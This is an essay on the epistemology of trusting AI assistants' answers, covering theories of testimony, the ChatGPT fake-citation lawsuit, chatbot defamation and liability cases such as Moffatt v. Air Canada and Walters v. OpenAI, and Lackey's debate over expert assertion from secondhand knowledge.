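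Local reductionism seems to demand too much of some hearers. A three-year-old learns many things from her parents, but she hasn't lived long enough to check their record. A traveller in a new country seems justified in believing a stranger who tells him the hotel is three blocks away, although he knows almost nothing about the stranger. Tim Kenyon replies that the traveller can draw on other information about the context, for example that people rarely gain anything by misdirecting tourists. This reply doesn't help with the child, but Fricker makes an exception for young children.

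Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless she has an undefeated defeater. This accommodates both the child and the traveller, but it also seems to license gullibility. Suppose you see aliens drop a notebook that appears to say in English that tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no reason to doubt the report, but Lackey, who devised the case, thinks it would be irrational to believe it. You don't know whether aliens tend to tell the truth, or whether the marks mean in their language what they mean in English. Some non-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, therefore require hearers to watch for defeaters. This may not solve the problem, since an alert reader of the notebook might still find no defeater.

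Lackey's hybrid view requires that the speaker actually be reliable and that the hearer have enough positive reasons to make relying on the speaker not irrational. These reasons can be much weaker than reductionists demand because they don't have to justify the belief on their own.

### The lawyer and a question at dinner

A local reductionist would say that Schwartz never had good enough reasons to believe ChatGPT. He had no experience of it, and he trusted it mainly because he was wrong about what kind of program it was. He did confirm two of its cases on his firm's research service, which is the beginning of a track record, but he couldn't find *Varghese*. Fricker's method gives the same result, because the best explanation of ChatGPT's output was that it had generated text to fit Schwartz's request for supporting cases.

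For a non-reductionist, the date matters. If Schwartz had not yet searched for *Varghese* on 1 March, he may have had no defeater and so may have been entitled to his belief. (Castel could not settle when he searched.) By 25 April he had the failed search, Avianca's brief and the judge's order, and any one of them should have stopped him. Critics will say that the lenient verdict about March excuses gullibility. Goldberg and Henderson can reply that if he had not yet searched, even though he knew of free websites where he could look up a citation, he was not on the lookout for defeaters.

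On Lackey's view, Schwartz's belief would have lacked justification even if he had been blameless and had decent reasons for it, because ChatGPT was not a reliable source of federal case law.

LoDuca trusted a person, Schwartz, who had been his colleague for more than 25 years. Schwartz had an excellent track record, but LoDuca knew he was unfamiliar with federal law, so that record gave LoDuca little reason to rely on him about this question. Castel also held LoDuca to a lawyer's duty to inquire for himself before signing, which requires more than reasonable belief.

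A lower-stakes case is someone at dinner who asks an assistant how tall the Eiffel Tower is. A local reductionist can allow her to believe the answer if she has often seen the assistant's answers to similar questions confirmed. A first-time user is worse off than the traveller, who at least has a lifetime's experience of people. A non-reductionist will let both users believe the answer if the default right covers machines. On Lackey's view, the users need only modest reasons, but the assistant must be reliable about famous monuments. This verdict seems the most sensible. The low stakes may excuse the users from looking up the height, but they don't make the answer more likely to be true.

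### Whether the default right covers assistants

Burge based his argument for a default right on the intelligibility of a message, whereas Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, based his on human nature. Reid thought that people are disposed to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them and to sense when someone is not to be trusted. Training can give an assistant something like the disposition to tell the truth if developers reward correct answers and abstention, but this depends on the product, and an update can remove it. The hearer's sense of whom to distrust developed around people, and it is not much help with a fake court opinion that includes judges' names and a docket number.

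Other defences appeal to shared norms. People expect one another to be truthful and penalise those who are not, so a hearer can usually rely on a speaker without investigating her. A lawyer who invents cases risks her reputation and her licence. ChatGPT faced no such risk, and Castel penalised the people who had relied on it. Companies do have some incentive to make assistants accurate, since errors can drive customers away. But they also have an incentive to make answers pleasing, and users often can't tell whether a pleasing answer is accurate.

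Neither defence supports a default right to trust assistants as such. A narrower right could cover only those assistants that developers have made truthful. It would require the source to be reliable, as Lackey does, but would not require the user to have any reason to think so.

Talking toys also raise a new version of the objection about children, because a three-year-old may believe a toy as readily as she believes her mother. Fricker's exception explains how the child can learn from her mother, but if it covers anything that talks, she is also justified in believing a toy that gets everything wrong.

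DuVall concludes that language models are not credible as ordinary testifiers on reductionist, non-reductionist or hybrid views, although they can be credible experts under the right conditions. This is too sweeping about reductionism, because a user who has tested a model thoroughly has the kind of evidence that reductionists ask for. DuVall does allow, in the introduction, that a hearer who puts in enough work can trust a model as an ordinary testifier.

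### Magnus on the usual ways of judging a source

A user without a default right to believe what she reads needs some way to judge it. Magnus considers five methods people use to judge claims they find online and argues that none of them works for chatbots.

People often rely on a source's authority, but Magnus thinks a chatbot can't have any because it models only what people say, not the world they talk about. People also judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, but training on experts' prose gives a chatbot their style whether or not its claims are true. A reader can also reject implausible claims. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, for instance, it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. But plausibility is a weak reason to accept a chatbot's claim, because the chatbot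 does not distinguish an assertion from a guess.

Another method is to test a source on what you already know. This works with a human expert because it would be a coincidence if her reliability ended exactly where your knowledge does. But ChatGPT gave Magnus fairly good answers about inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, and terrible ones about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a closely related topic that appears in only a handful of papers. Finally, you can consult several sources. Magnus argues that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. If you are going to consult traditional sources as well, there seems to be little reason to ask the chatbot at all.

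The argument about authority is the least convincing, since automated station announcements have no model of the world either and are still an authority on trains. Magnus's point about testing is stronger. It counts against anyone who tries an assistant on a few familiar topics and then trusts it on an obscure one, but less against systematic tests with thousands of questions. Magnus doubts that a single accuracy figure could mean much, because results vary with the topic, the wording and the version. That is a good reason to test each version on many topics, as evaluation companies now do. Magnus cautiously concludes that people shouldn't trust a chatbot unless they can clearly explain why they do.

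### The assistant as a reporter

Ted Mark has proposed one such reason. In an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), he treats a language model as a device for reporting what someone else would say. A user is justified in believing a claim from a model if four conditions hold:

1. Some speaker is an authority on the subject.
2. That speaker has asserted the claim.
3. The model reliably reports the content of the assertion.
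4. The user justifiably believes that the model is a reliable reporter of it.

*Varghese* fails the second condition because no court ever issued the decision. The date of the Forth Bridge plausibly meets the first two conditions. The proposal resembles the chain view, but it requires an earlier speaker to have asserted the claim with authority rather than to have known it. It could therefore cover the physicists who published a result they did not believe.

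Mark offers these as sufficient conditions, so a belief that fails one of them might be justified in some other way. The user's belief that the foreman did not sign the order for steel would need some other justification, because nobody had asserted that before the assistant did. The second condition, which requires an actual assertion, is also in tension with reporting what an authority would say. A model can imitate well what a judge would say about bankruptcy without any judge having said it. ChatGPT's inventions were roughly imitations of this kind, though poor ones.

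The fourth condition is the hardest for ordinary users to meet. Like local reductionism, it requires positive reasons to trust the model as a reporter. A user can get them by comparing the model's report with the original source, but an answer recalled from training usually doesn't identify that source.

### How often users check

People appear to check AI answers less often than they say they do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 per cent of participants said that they always verify a model's output, 51 per cent said that they do so selectively and 11 per cent said never. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), the rates at which people used an assistant's references were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. Some of those interviewed for *When Should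 I Trust This?* (2026) said that opening the sources can feel like too much effort.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges from real conversation logs in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7 per cent of these, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. A language model classified the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the positive labels sampled. The logs don't show whether users looked elsewhere, so some may have checked without mentioning it. But the figure also includes users who just asked "Are you sure?", the kind of check Schwartz made. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which users who relied too heavily on a model adopted its answer even when they had hesitated and asked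 it follow-up questions.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied when people check a chatbot's answers against other sources. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that displayed an answer to each. The chatbot was wrong on three of the six, chosen at random. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked regardless of the question, and others never did. Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, rather than on the answer they were shown.

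This is more serious than infrequent checking, since nobody needs to look up every harmless fact. Goldberg and Henderson require hearers to be sensitive to signs that something is wrong. Checking every answer will catch many errors even without this sensitivity, but a person who never checks has no protection when an answer is false. Participants also agreed with a wrong answer more often when the chatbot had a warm conversational style.

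Participants who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. This need not contradict Magnus's claim that asking a second chatbot helps little, because the experimenters had planted the errors in their own chatbot, and other systems had no special tendency to repeat them. Two assistants that had learned the same wrong birthday from the same twenty websites would probably both repeat it.

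## The airline chatbot and the accused radio host: who answers for a false statement

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada decided that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a company's website against another. The case concerns a trip that Jake Moffatt made in November 2022 after their grandmother died. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date. Moffatt could have caught the mistake by following the link on the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer, which led to a page saying that the airline does not accept requests after the trip.

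Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for a refund on 17 November and spent months pursuing it. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree. Before the tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It never explained this argument. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took it to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for the whole site.

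Moffatt still had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. The airline also did not explain why a customer should trust the linked page more than the chatbot. Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

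The finding that Moffatt relied reasonably on the chatbot comes close to a judgement about warrant. Even a local reductionist could accept it, since an airline normally knows its own refund rules and customers have some reason to expect it to state them correctly. But Moffatt's belief that they could claim later was false, so it was not knowledge. Liability for a careless statement depends on a loss, unlike warrant, which depends on how the hearer came to believe the statement. If the chatbot had made up the 90-day rule and the airline's policy happened to match, Moffatt would still have lacked knowledge, but they would have received the refund and had nothing to sue over.

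### An invented accusation

Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued over an answer that ChatGPT gave to somebody else. A journalist named Riehl was using it to research a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. According to the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he gave it. After further questions, it described a complaint in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzling its money and manipulating its financial records. When Riehl asked for the full text, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, ChatGPT produced a fabricated complaint with the wrong case number, and the real one contained none of the statements about Walters. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

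In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia ruled for OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, sets out three independent grounds for the decision.

The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output to state actual facts about Walters. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and ChatGPT had told him it could not read the document. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that Riehl admitted he did not believe the accusation.

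Cason also found that Walters had not shown fault. Walters had to prove at least negligence and, as a public figure, "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. His lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up falsehoods about people. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports Cason's answer that this would make OpenAI liable for errors however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Finally, Cason ruled against Walters on harm, since the only reader had neither believed nor published the accusation and Walters had not asked OpenAI for a retraction.

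Any one of these grounds would have been enough, so the ruling doesn't show that OpenAI would win against someone whose employer read a similar accusation and fired him. The standard of care is also unsettled. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman welcomes the result but warns that measuring a company against industry standards raises questions that are expensive to answer about what the industry is and what its standards are.

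The first ground resembles a finding that Riehl had a defeater, though he had several, some much stronger than others. ChatGPT's reply that it couldn't open the link gave him a specific reason to doubt whatever it went on to say about the document. The general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes is weaker, because it appears beside true and false answers alike. By the rule for updating odds that made Schwartz's question to ChatGPT nearly worthless, the notice can't help a user tell the invented complaint from the date of the Forth Bridge. A user who thought ChatGPT was never wrong may learn otherwise from the notice, but if it removed all warrant on its own, nobody could reasonably believe anything ChatGPT says. A court may still give the notice weight, because the court has to decide how a reader would take ChatGPT's words.

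The American think tank AEI approves of this because it encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. OpenAI's terms of service, for example, require users to evaluate output for accuracy. But companies also advertise their products, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, compare the advertising with the warnings. Microsoft described its Bing assistant as "like having a research assistant" and also told users to double-check the facts before making decisions. Reading both statements gives a user little idea of how much to rely on the assistant.

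### Later cases in America and Germany

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, claims the kind of harm that Walters could not show. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers told the company they had read in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the government had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the complaint says that none of the pages Google cited supported the claim. Google then had the case moved to federal court.

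Other disputes have ended without a public ruling on the main question. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026) lists one that went to arbitration and another that the activist Robby Starbuck settled four months after suing. He had alleged that a chatbot named him as a participant in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Cases are still arriving, and Search Engine Journal reports that a performer named MacIsaac has sued Google, blaming a false AI summary about criminal offences for a cancelled concert.

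German courts have given less weight to warnings. In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* explains that Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" alongside the names of the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. Users who ran those searches read that the company was known for dubious business practices. Google's system had confused the publishers with other firms. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* adds that a similar answer appeared even after the publishers had sent Google a formal warning.

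Google relied on the protection that search engines have when they list other people's content, and argued that it had not adopted that content as its own (UTS, 2026). The court disagreed because the overview combined material from several sources into an independent answer with a structure that none of them had. It also rejected the defence that users can check for themselves (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*). Google said it would appeal, according to a Reuters report cited in TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

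A month earlier, an appeal court in Hamm had ordered a cosmetic surgery clinic to stop its chatbot from making false claims about the clinic's doctors. The chatbot had given the two managing directors specialist titles they did not hold. The case concerned misleading customers, not defamation. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) notes that the judgment was not yet final. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the case with *Moffatt* because the Hamm court also rejected the idea that a company's chatbot is a third party.

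When the Munich court refused to let Google shift the burden of checking to users, it decided who should be liable for a falsehood, but not whether users were wise to believe the overview. A user who accepted the claim about GeraMond without checking it may have been careless even if Google alone was liable, just as a pedestrian may be careless even when the driver is legally at fault.

### Taking someone's word

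Some philosophers connect responsibility and warrant much more closely. On the assurance view, which Richard Moran has developed in most detail, a hearer's reason to believe a statement comes from the speaker's taking responsibility for its truth. If you learn from a friend's diary that she is moving abroad, you have evidence, and you must judge for yourself what it is worth. If she tells you that she is moving, she also invites you to rely on her word. You can then complain to her if what she said turns out to be false, and you can send anyone who challenges your belief to her for the grounds.

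This view explains why people feel betrayed by a lie but not by a broken thermometer. It would also mean that whether people should believe an assistant's statements depends largely on who answers for them. If nobody takes responsibility for "1890", the user with the worksheet lacks the reason to believe it that ordinary testimony would give her, although she may have other kinds of evidence.

Lackey's objection uses an eavesdropper. Two colleagues think they are alone in their office, and one tells the other that their boss is having an affair. The speaker is truthful and has excellent grounds. A third colleague overhears and believes it too. The speaker gave her word only to the colleague she was addressing, but the eavesdropper seems to have just as good a reason to believe what she said. If so, her assurance adds nothing to either listener's warrant. An assurance also doesn't make a statement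 reliable, since a misinformed person can sincerely vouch for a falsehood.

A defender can reply that the two hearers differ, because only the one the speaker addressed can complain to her afterwards or pass a challenge back to her. This difference is real, but it seems to be about what people owe one another rather than how likely the boss is to be having an affair. If a friend had read the airline chatbot's answer over Moffatt's shoulder, the friend would have had the same reason to believe in the 90-day rule, but no claim to Moffatt's $650.88.

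*Walters* departs even further from the assurance view. Walters was neither the speaker nor the hearer, and nobody had assured him of anything. Defamation law protects the people whom statements are about, so a company could owe Walters compensation without having assured Riehl that the statement was true.

Responsibility can still help a hearer indirectly. An airline that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has a motive to prevent them, and a customer who knows this has some evidence that the answers are accurate. But the friend looking over the customer's shoulder can use the same evidence.

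### Arguments that assistants cannot assert

If assurance does matter, someone has to give it, and several philosophers argue that an assistant can't. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. The first is that a system's outputs have a descriptive function, roughly, that they are supposed to be true or informative. A model that has only been pretrained fails this because it merely produces probable text, but later training for correctness may give its outputs one. The second is that those who deal with the system can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion.

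In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) say that sanctioning requires hearers to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and the loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. People can keep a record of an assistant's errors, and training on their ratings can make it sensitive to their assessments. Butlin and Viebahn think that current systems fail only the last condition, because nothing is good or bad for them. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting wrong readings. It responds to criticism, but it would be odd to say that anyone had punished it or that it had asserted the temperature.

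The example is persuasive about assertion, but it also shows that the last condition matters little to the hearer's warrant. The recalibrated thermometer is a better guide to the temperature even though it cannot care about the complaints. Sanctions help to make human speakers reliable because people take more care when they have a reputation to lose. If training can make an assistant with nothing to lose equally reliable, the user is no worse off.

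Williams and Bayne prefer a middle position. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when you ask what she did today is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may not grasp the norms of assertion or care about her credibility. They call this proto-assertion, and they put chatbots in the same broad category because chatbots can explain, defend and retract what they say. The category sensibly describes abilities that come in degrees, but it is less helpful about responsibility, since we would not hold a toddler legally responsible for a false answer.

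Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts instead from Paul Grice's idea that conversation is cooperative. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. In a joint project, this respect must be mutual, or one side is taking advantage of the other. You owe a friend an explanation if you walk away while she is mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the window while it is still answering. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for you, since otherwise you would have to return it. Without such respect, it cannot be a cooperative speaker and so cannot assert.

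Some people feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who dislike hurting a dog in a video game, even though they know the dog isn't real.

The weak step is the inference from how we may treat chatbots to what dispositions they have. Almotahari suggests that we owe chatbots no respect because disrespect can't harm them, for instance by making them feel small. If so, our freedom to close the chat window may show only that a chatbot can't be hurt, and it could still be disposed to give relevant and true answers. Almotahari would say that any disposition that plays the same role in conversation must create the same obligation to show respect. But he already allows that adults may show such respect to very young children, who owe none in return. Someone who thinks assistants can cooperate could ask for another exception where the cooperative party has nothing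 at stake.

His conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because he reserves "assertion" for the way people pass on knowledge by giving their word in a shared inquiry. He allows that chatbots may pass on knowledge differently, as reliable clocks or animal signals do. The user could therefore learn the date of the bridge from an assistant even if it asserted nothing in his sense.

Sparrow and Flenady go further, arguing that a machine's output is "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for it. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something commits the speaker to defending it with reasons and acting on what follows from it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave does not really mean it. Machines can't take on such commitments, they argue, because machines can't be responsible for anything. But it may be unfair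 to make people vouch for statements they can't verify, a problem Sparrow and Flenady call the testimony gap. A forum essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, makes the related point that someone who asserts a claim implies that it has survived a process of weighing evidence, and that the process will continue if the hearer questions it.

"Worthless" is too strong by Sparrow and Flenady's own account. They discuss Brandom's parrot, which reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. The parrot asserts nothing, but they accept that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. They also accept that a person may watch a machine long enough to conclude that its output reliably matches the facts, and then form beliefs from that output on her own responsibility. So the evidence comes from the correlation between output and fact, and vouching determines who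 must answer if the correlation fails. Vouching does improve the evidence when the person who vouches has tested the machine, as Sparrow and Flenady say she usually should, but only because of the testing.

### A company as the speaker

A company can be sued, shamed and made to pay, so perhaps it asserts things through its assistant. Philip Nickel proposed this kind of account in 2013, using the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father makes the request to the shopkeeper through her. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel apply a similar idea to a police department whose computer issues traffic fines.

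Williams and Bayne raise two difficulties. The first is that in most conversations with a general chatbot, no person or company is in the father's position, because nobody had the particular message in mind. The second is a dilemma they take from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy that merely delivers a message, like someone reading out a script, is only a conduit, and an assistant that composes its own answers seems to be more than that. But a proxy that is free to interpret what its principal thinks is itself making assertions about the principal's views, so we are back to asking whether an assistant can assert.

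The first difficulty is fairly easy to answer in the case of Air Canada's chatbot. The airline put it on the website to tell customers about its own fares, and nobody is better placed to state its refund terms. A company can contradict itself, as Air Canada would have done if a badly briefed employee had given Moffatt the same answer. So the airline could have asserted what the chatbot said, odd as that sounds when none of its staff wrote the answer and its own web page contradicted it. The dilemma is harder to escape, since an employee can speak for herself. The best reply is that the airline endorsed the chatbot's answers about fares in advance, as a person might sign a letter before a secretary fills in the details. Rivers did not need any such theory, because the law required only a misleading statement on the airline's website and a lack of reasonable care.

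The damages equalled the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare, so Moffatt ended up paying what they would have paid if the chatbot had been right. This unusual result was possible because the statement concerned the airline's own terms. A company can honour a statement about its own prices, but OpenAI had no way to make it true that Walters was an embezzler.

The proxy account fits *Walters* badly. OpenAI had no view about the foundation's lawsuit, and it told users in its terms of service not to treat ChatGPT's output as a sole source of factual information, which is close to the opposite of endorsing the answers in advance. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, reaches a similar conclusion about general assistants. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But if a future Alexa that is still learning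 from its owner wrongly tells you the sun is shining, Löhr thinks neither Amazon nor its engineers owe you one, because they did not control the statement. Löhr concludes we must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots themselves or accept that they do not really speak.

Lack of control over a particular sentence is a weaker excuse than Löhr suggests. Air Canada may not have been able to predict what its chatbot would tell Moffatt, but it could have tested the chatbot on questions about refunds. Löhr can reply that he is concerned with what one speaker owes another in conversation, which a duty to test products does not cover. That is fair, but it may be that nobody owes the user this conversational obligation and that she can manage without it.

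The Munich ruling shows why legal attribution can't settle who asserted something. The court treated the AI Overview's answer about the publishers as Google's own, even though AI Overviews answer questions about almost anything and Google expressly denied adopting their content. Courts can have good reasons to hold a company liable for statements it never meant to vouch for. If Cason had ruled against OpenAI on similar grounds, Riehl would have had no better reason to believe the accusation.

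A company with a general assistant could state how often the assistant is right about, say, the dates of public buildings, as a thermometer's maker states its margin of error. This would be an ordinary assertion about the company's own product, more modest than vouching for each answer, and the company could check it beforehand and be held to it. The user's warrant for "1890" would then depend on whether the stated rate was accurate and whether her question was like those used to measure it.

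### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues think that developers should have to do more than avoid defaming people. They are concerned mainly with what they call careless speech: confident answers that contain small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or one-sided accounts. Unlike an invented embezzlement charge, a slightly wrong summary of a historical dispute has no obvious victim who can sue, but millions of such summaries could gradually degrade what people learn in schools and from public debate. European law imposes few duties to tell the truth, and most of those apply only to particular professions, sectors or state bodies.

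They propose a legal duty on the providers of general-purpose models to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their models with "ground truth", the facts against which one can judge an answer, and make them draw on a plural and representative range of sources. Open, democratic processes would help decide how to do this. Unlike the rules developers write for their own assistants, this duty would be legally binding. They consider the most promising precedent to be a decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

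One worry is who would decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that eliminating every falsehood would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge, and they doubt that one could exist. This is hardly a problem for the opening date of a bridge, but a regulator with the power to penalise wrong answers about the causes of a war could end up enforcing an official history. The requirement of plural sources is meant to guard against this, but it can make an assistant less accurate when a question has a single answer. For example, an assistant should not give a councillor's wrong birthday the same weight as the right one, even if twenty websites have copied it.

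If a provider breaches the duty whenever an answer is false, the duty is the strict liability that Cason refused to impose. A duty to take reasonable steps, which "minimise" suggests, is more defensible, but courts would need a standard for those steps and would again face Goldman's questions about industry standards. Providers might also comply by making their assistants decline more questions. That would be an improvement for questions about little-known birthdays, but a loss for questions the assistant would usually have answered correctly.

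Wachter and colleagues support their proposal by calling language models "incidental truth tellers", whose true answers are accidents of probability and human feedback. This is exaggerated, because a model that gives Einstein's birthday correctly isn't lucky in the way it would be if it correctly guessed the weekday on which the labourer started. But the case for a duty doesn't depend on the exaggeration, since companies influence how often their models guess, and a law could give them a stronger reason to care about it.

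If such a law worked, it would give users better warrant by making the answers more reliable. On Lackey's view, this would help even a user who had never heard of the law, provided she had some modest reason of her own to rely on the assistant. A local reductionist would also require her to have reason to think that the company was obeying the law, and an unenforced law would not give her that reason.

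## The doctor who repeats a colleague's diagnosis: is there a duty to check before asserting?

A company that may have to pay for its assistant's false statements has a reason to check them first. Philosophers disagree about whether speakers in general have a duty to check. Part of the disagreement concerns a doctor who tells her patient something she knows is true but still seems to have done something wrong.

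### A diagnosis taken on trust

Jennifer Lackey presented the case in *Assertion and isolated second-hand knowledge* (2011). Matilda, an oncologist for fifteen years, orders an ultrasound and an MRI for Derek, who has severe abdominal pain. The results arrive on her day off, so Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them and correctly diagnoses pancreatic cancer. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only the diagnosis. Matilda then tells Derek that she is very sorry, but he has pancreatic cancer.

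Matilda's knowledge is secondhand, because she knows the diagnosis only from Nancy. Lackey also calls it isolated, because Matilda knows almost nothing else relevant, such as the size of the tumour or what the scans showed. Lackey thinks Matilda should not have stated the diagnosis flatly. An oncologist should be able to explain or justify a diagnosis at least in part, and her patient has a right to expect this.

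The knowledge norm requires speakers to know what they assert. Many philosophers have assumed that knowledge is also enough for proper assertion, so that nobody can fault the grounds of a speaker who has it. Matilda's case seems to be a counterexample. *Norms of Assertion* (Carter and Gordon 2011) uses it to object to the whole debate. The usual norms differ over how much support a speaker needs, and someone who knows a claim satisfies all of them. If Matilda knows the diagnosis and still falls short, her problem must be something other than too little support. Carter and Gordon suggest that she lacks understanding, and that some assertions require it.

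The knowledge norm could survive this case. Benton points out in *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge* that a rule against asserting what you don't know does not imply that you may assert whatever you do know. The case is a bigger problem for someone who thinks the knowledge norm is the only rule about a speaker's grounds.

### What Derek could expect

One reply is that Matilda doesn't know the diagnosis, since a specialist perhaps can't learn that a patient has cancer from a student's word alone. Anderson, in *Knowledge and Assertion*, denies that Lackey's speakers both know what they say and lack the right to say it. But Lackey later changed Nancy from a student into a very competent colleague. Denying that Matilda knows the diagnosis is much harder in this version, unless hardly anyone learns anything from experts.

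Benton accepts that Matilda knows the diagnosis and changes a different detail. Suppose Nancy, now a fellow oncologist, is in the room when Matilda gives Derek the news. Matilda's grounds are the same, but her statement no longer seems improper, because Nancy can answer Derek's questions. Benton concludes that the original fault can't lie in Matilda's relation to the diagnosis. Derek can expect at most that somebody in the conversation can explain it.

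Perhaps, then, an expert should assert a diagnosis only if she knows it and has good reason to think that someone present can explain it. Benton finds even this too demanding, because Matilda could tell Derek that the diagnosis is not in doubt, but that she hasn't yet reviewed the results properly and they should meet again soon to discuss it. Lackey thinks Derek could still rightly resent being told this way. Benton replies that Derek's complaint would be about compassion or professional conduct, not about Matilda's evidence.

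Benton's argument seems stronger in this exchange. He also considers a version in which Matilda tells Derek, on Nancy's word alone, that he does not have cancer. This seems less objectionable, although a mistaken all-clear could be fatal. So some of the discomfort about the original case probably comes from expectations about how doctors should deliver bad news.

Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, describe an expert who relies on others and does nothing wrong. Sarah, a haematologist, orders blood tests for Jonathan. The laboratory sends her the data when they are hard to interpret, but only the result when the analysis is straightforward, because she would waste time reaching the same conclusion herself. Jonathan's case is straightforward, and she tells him that he is anaemic. Her knowledge is as secondhand and isolated as Matilda's, but the arrangement looks like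 a sensible way to run a hospital. Science also depends on such arrangements. During the COVID-19 pandemic, England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, reported many findings at televised briefings, and he could not have analysed most of the data himself.

Bird and Hills trace the fault in Lackey's cases to the expectations that a particular relationship creates. In another of her cases, a NASA manager testifies to a congressional committee about why the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart. He has neglected his duty to monitor the shuttle and is repeating what a co-worker told him that morning. The committee can feel cheated, because it invited him to apply his expertise to that question. It could not complain in the same way if an engineer testifying about nuclear power stations mentioned the cause of the disaster as an example, even if she too had heard it from colleagues. Bird and Hills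 speculate that they don't share Lackey's reaction to Matilda because they are used to a national health service, in which patients rely on the system more than on one expensive specialist.

They also argue that Lackey's view has an absurd consequence. Matilda isn't relying on her expertise in cancer when she says that Nancy is reliable, so she may say "Nancy knows that you have cancer, and if she knows it, you have it." But she may not draw the obvious conclusion and say "You have cancer." This is awkward, though the longer statement has the advantage of telling Derek whose judgement he is relying on.

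If the fault lies in a false expectation, Matilda can correct it by telling Derek where the diagnosis came from. This matters for assistants, which have at best secondhand access to most facts. Lackey's own standard, the ability to explain, is a poor test for them. Matilda would struggle to explain a diagnosis without having seen the scans, so a good explanation from her would be evidence that she had studied them. An assistant, however, can explain a drug dose fluently whether the dose is right or wrong.

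### Checking what one already knows

Matilda could have met Lackey's standard by looking at the scans herself. This would have counted as checking, because she would have been gathering more evidence about a claim she was already disposed to make. But if she already knew the diagnosis, some philosophers would say she had nothing left to find out.

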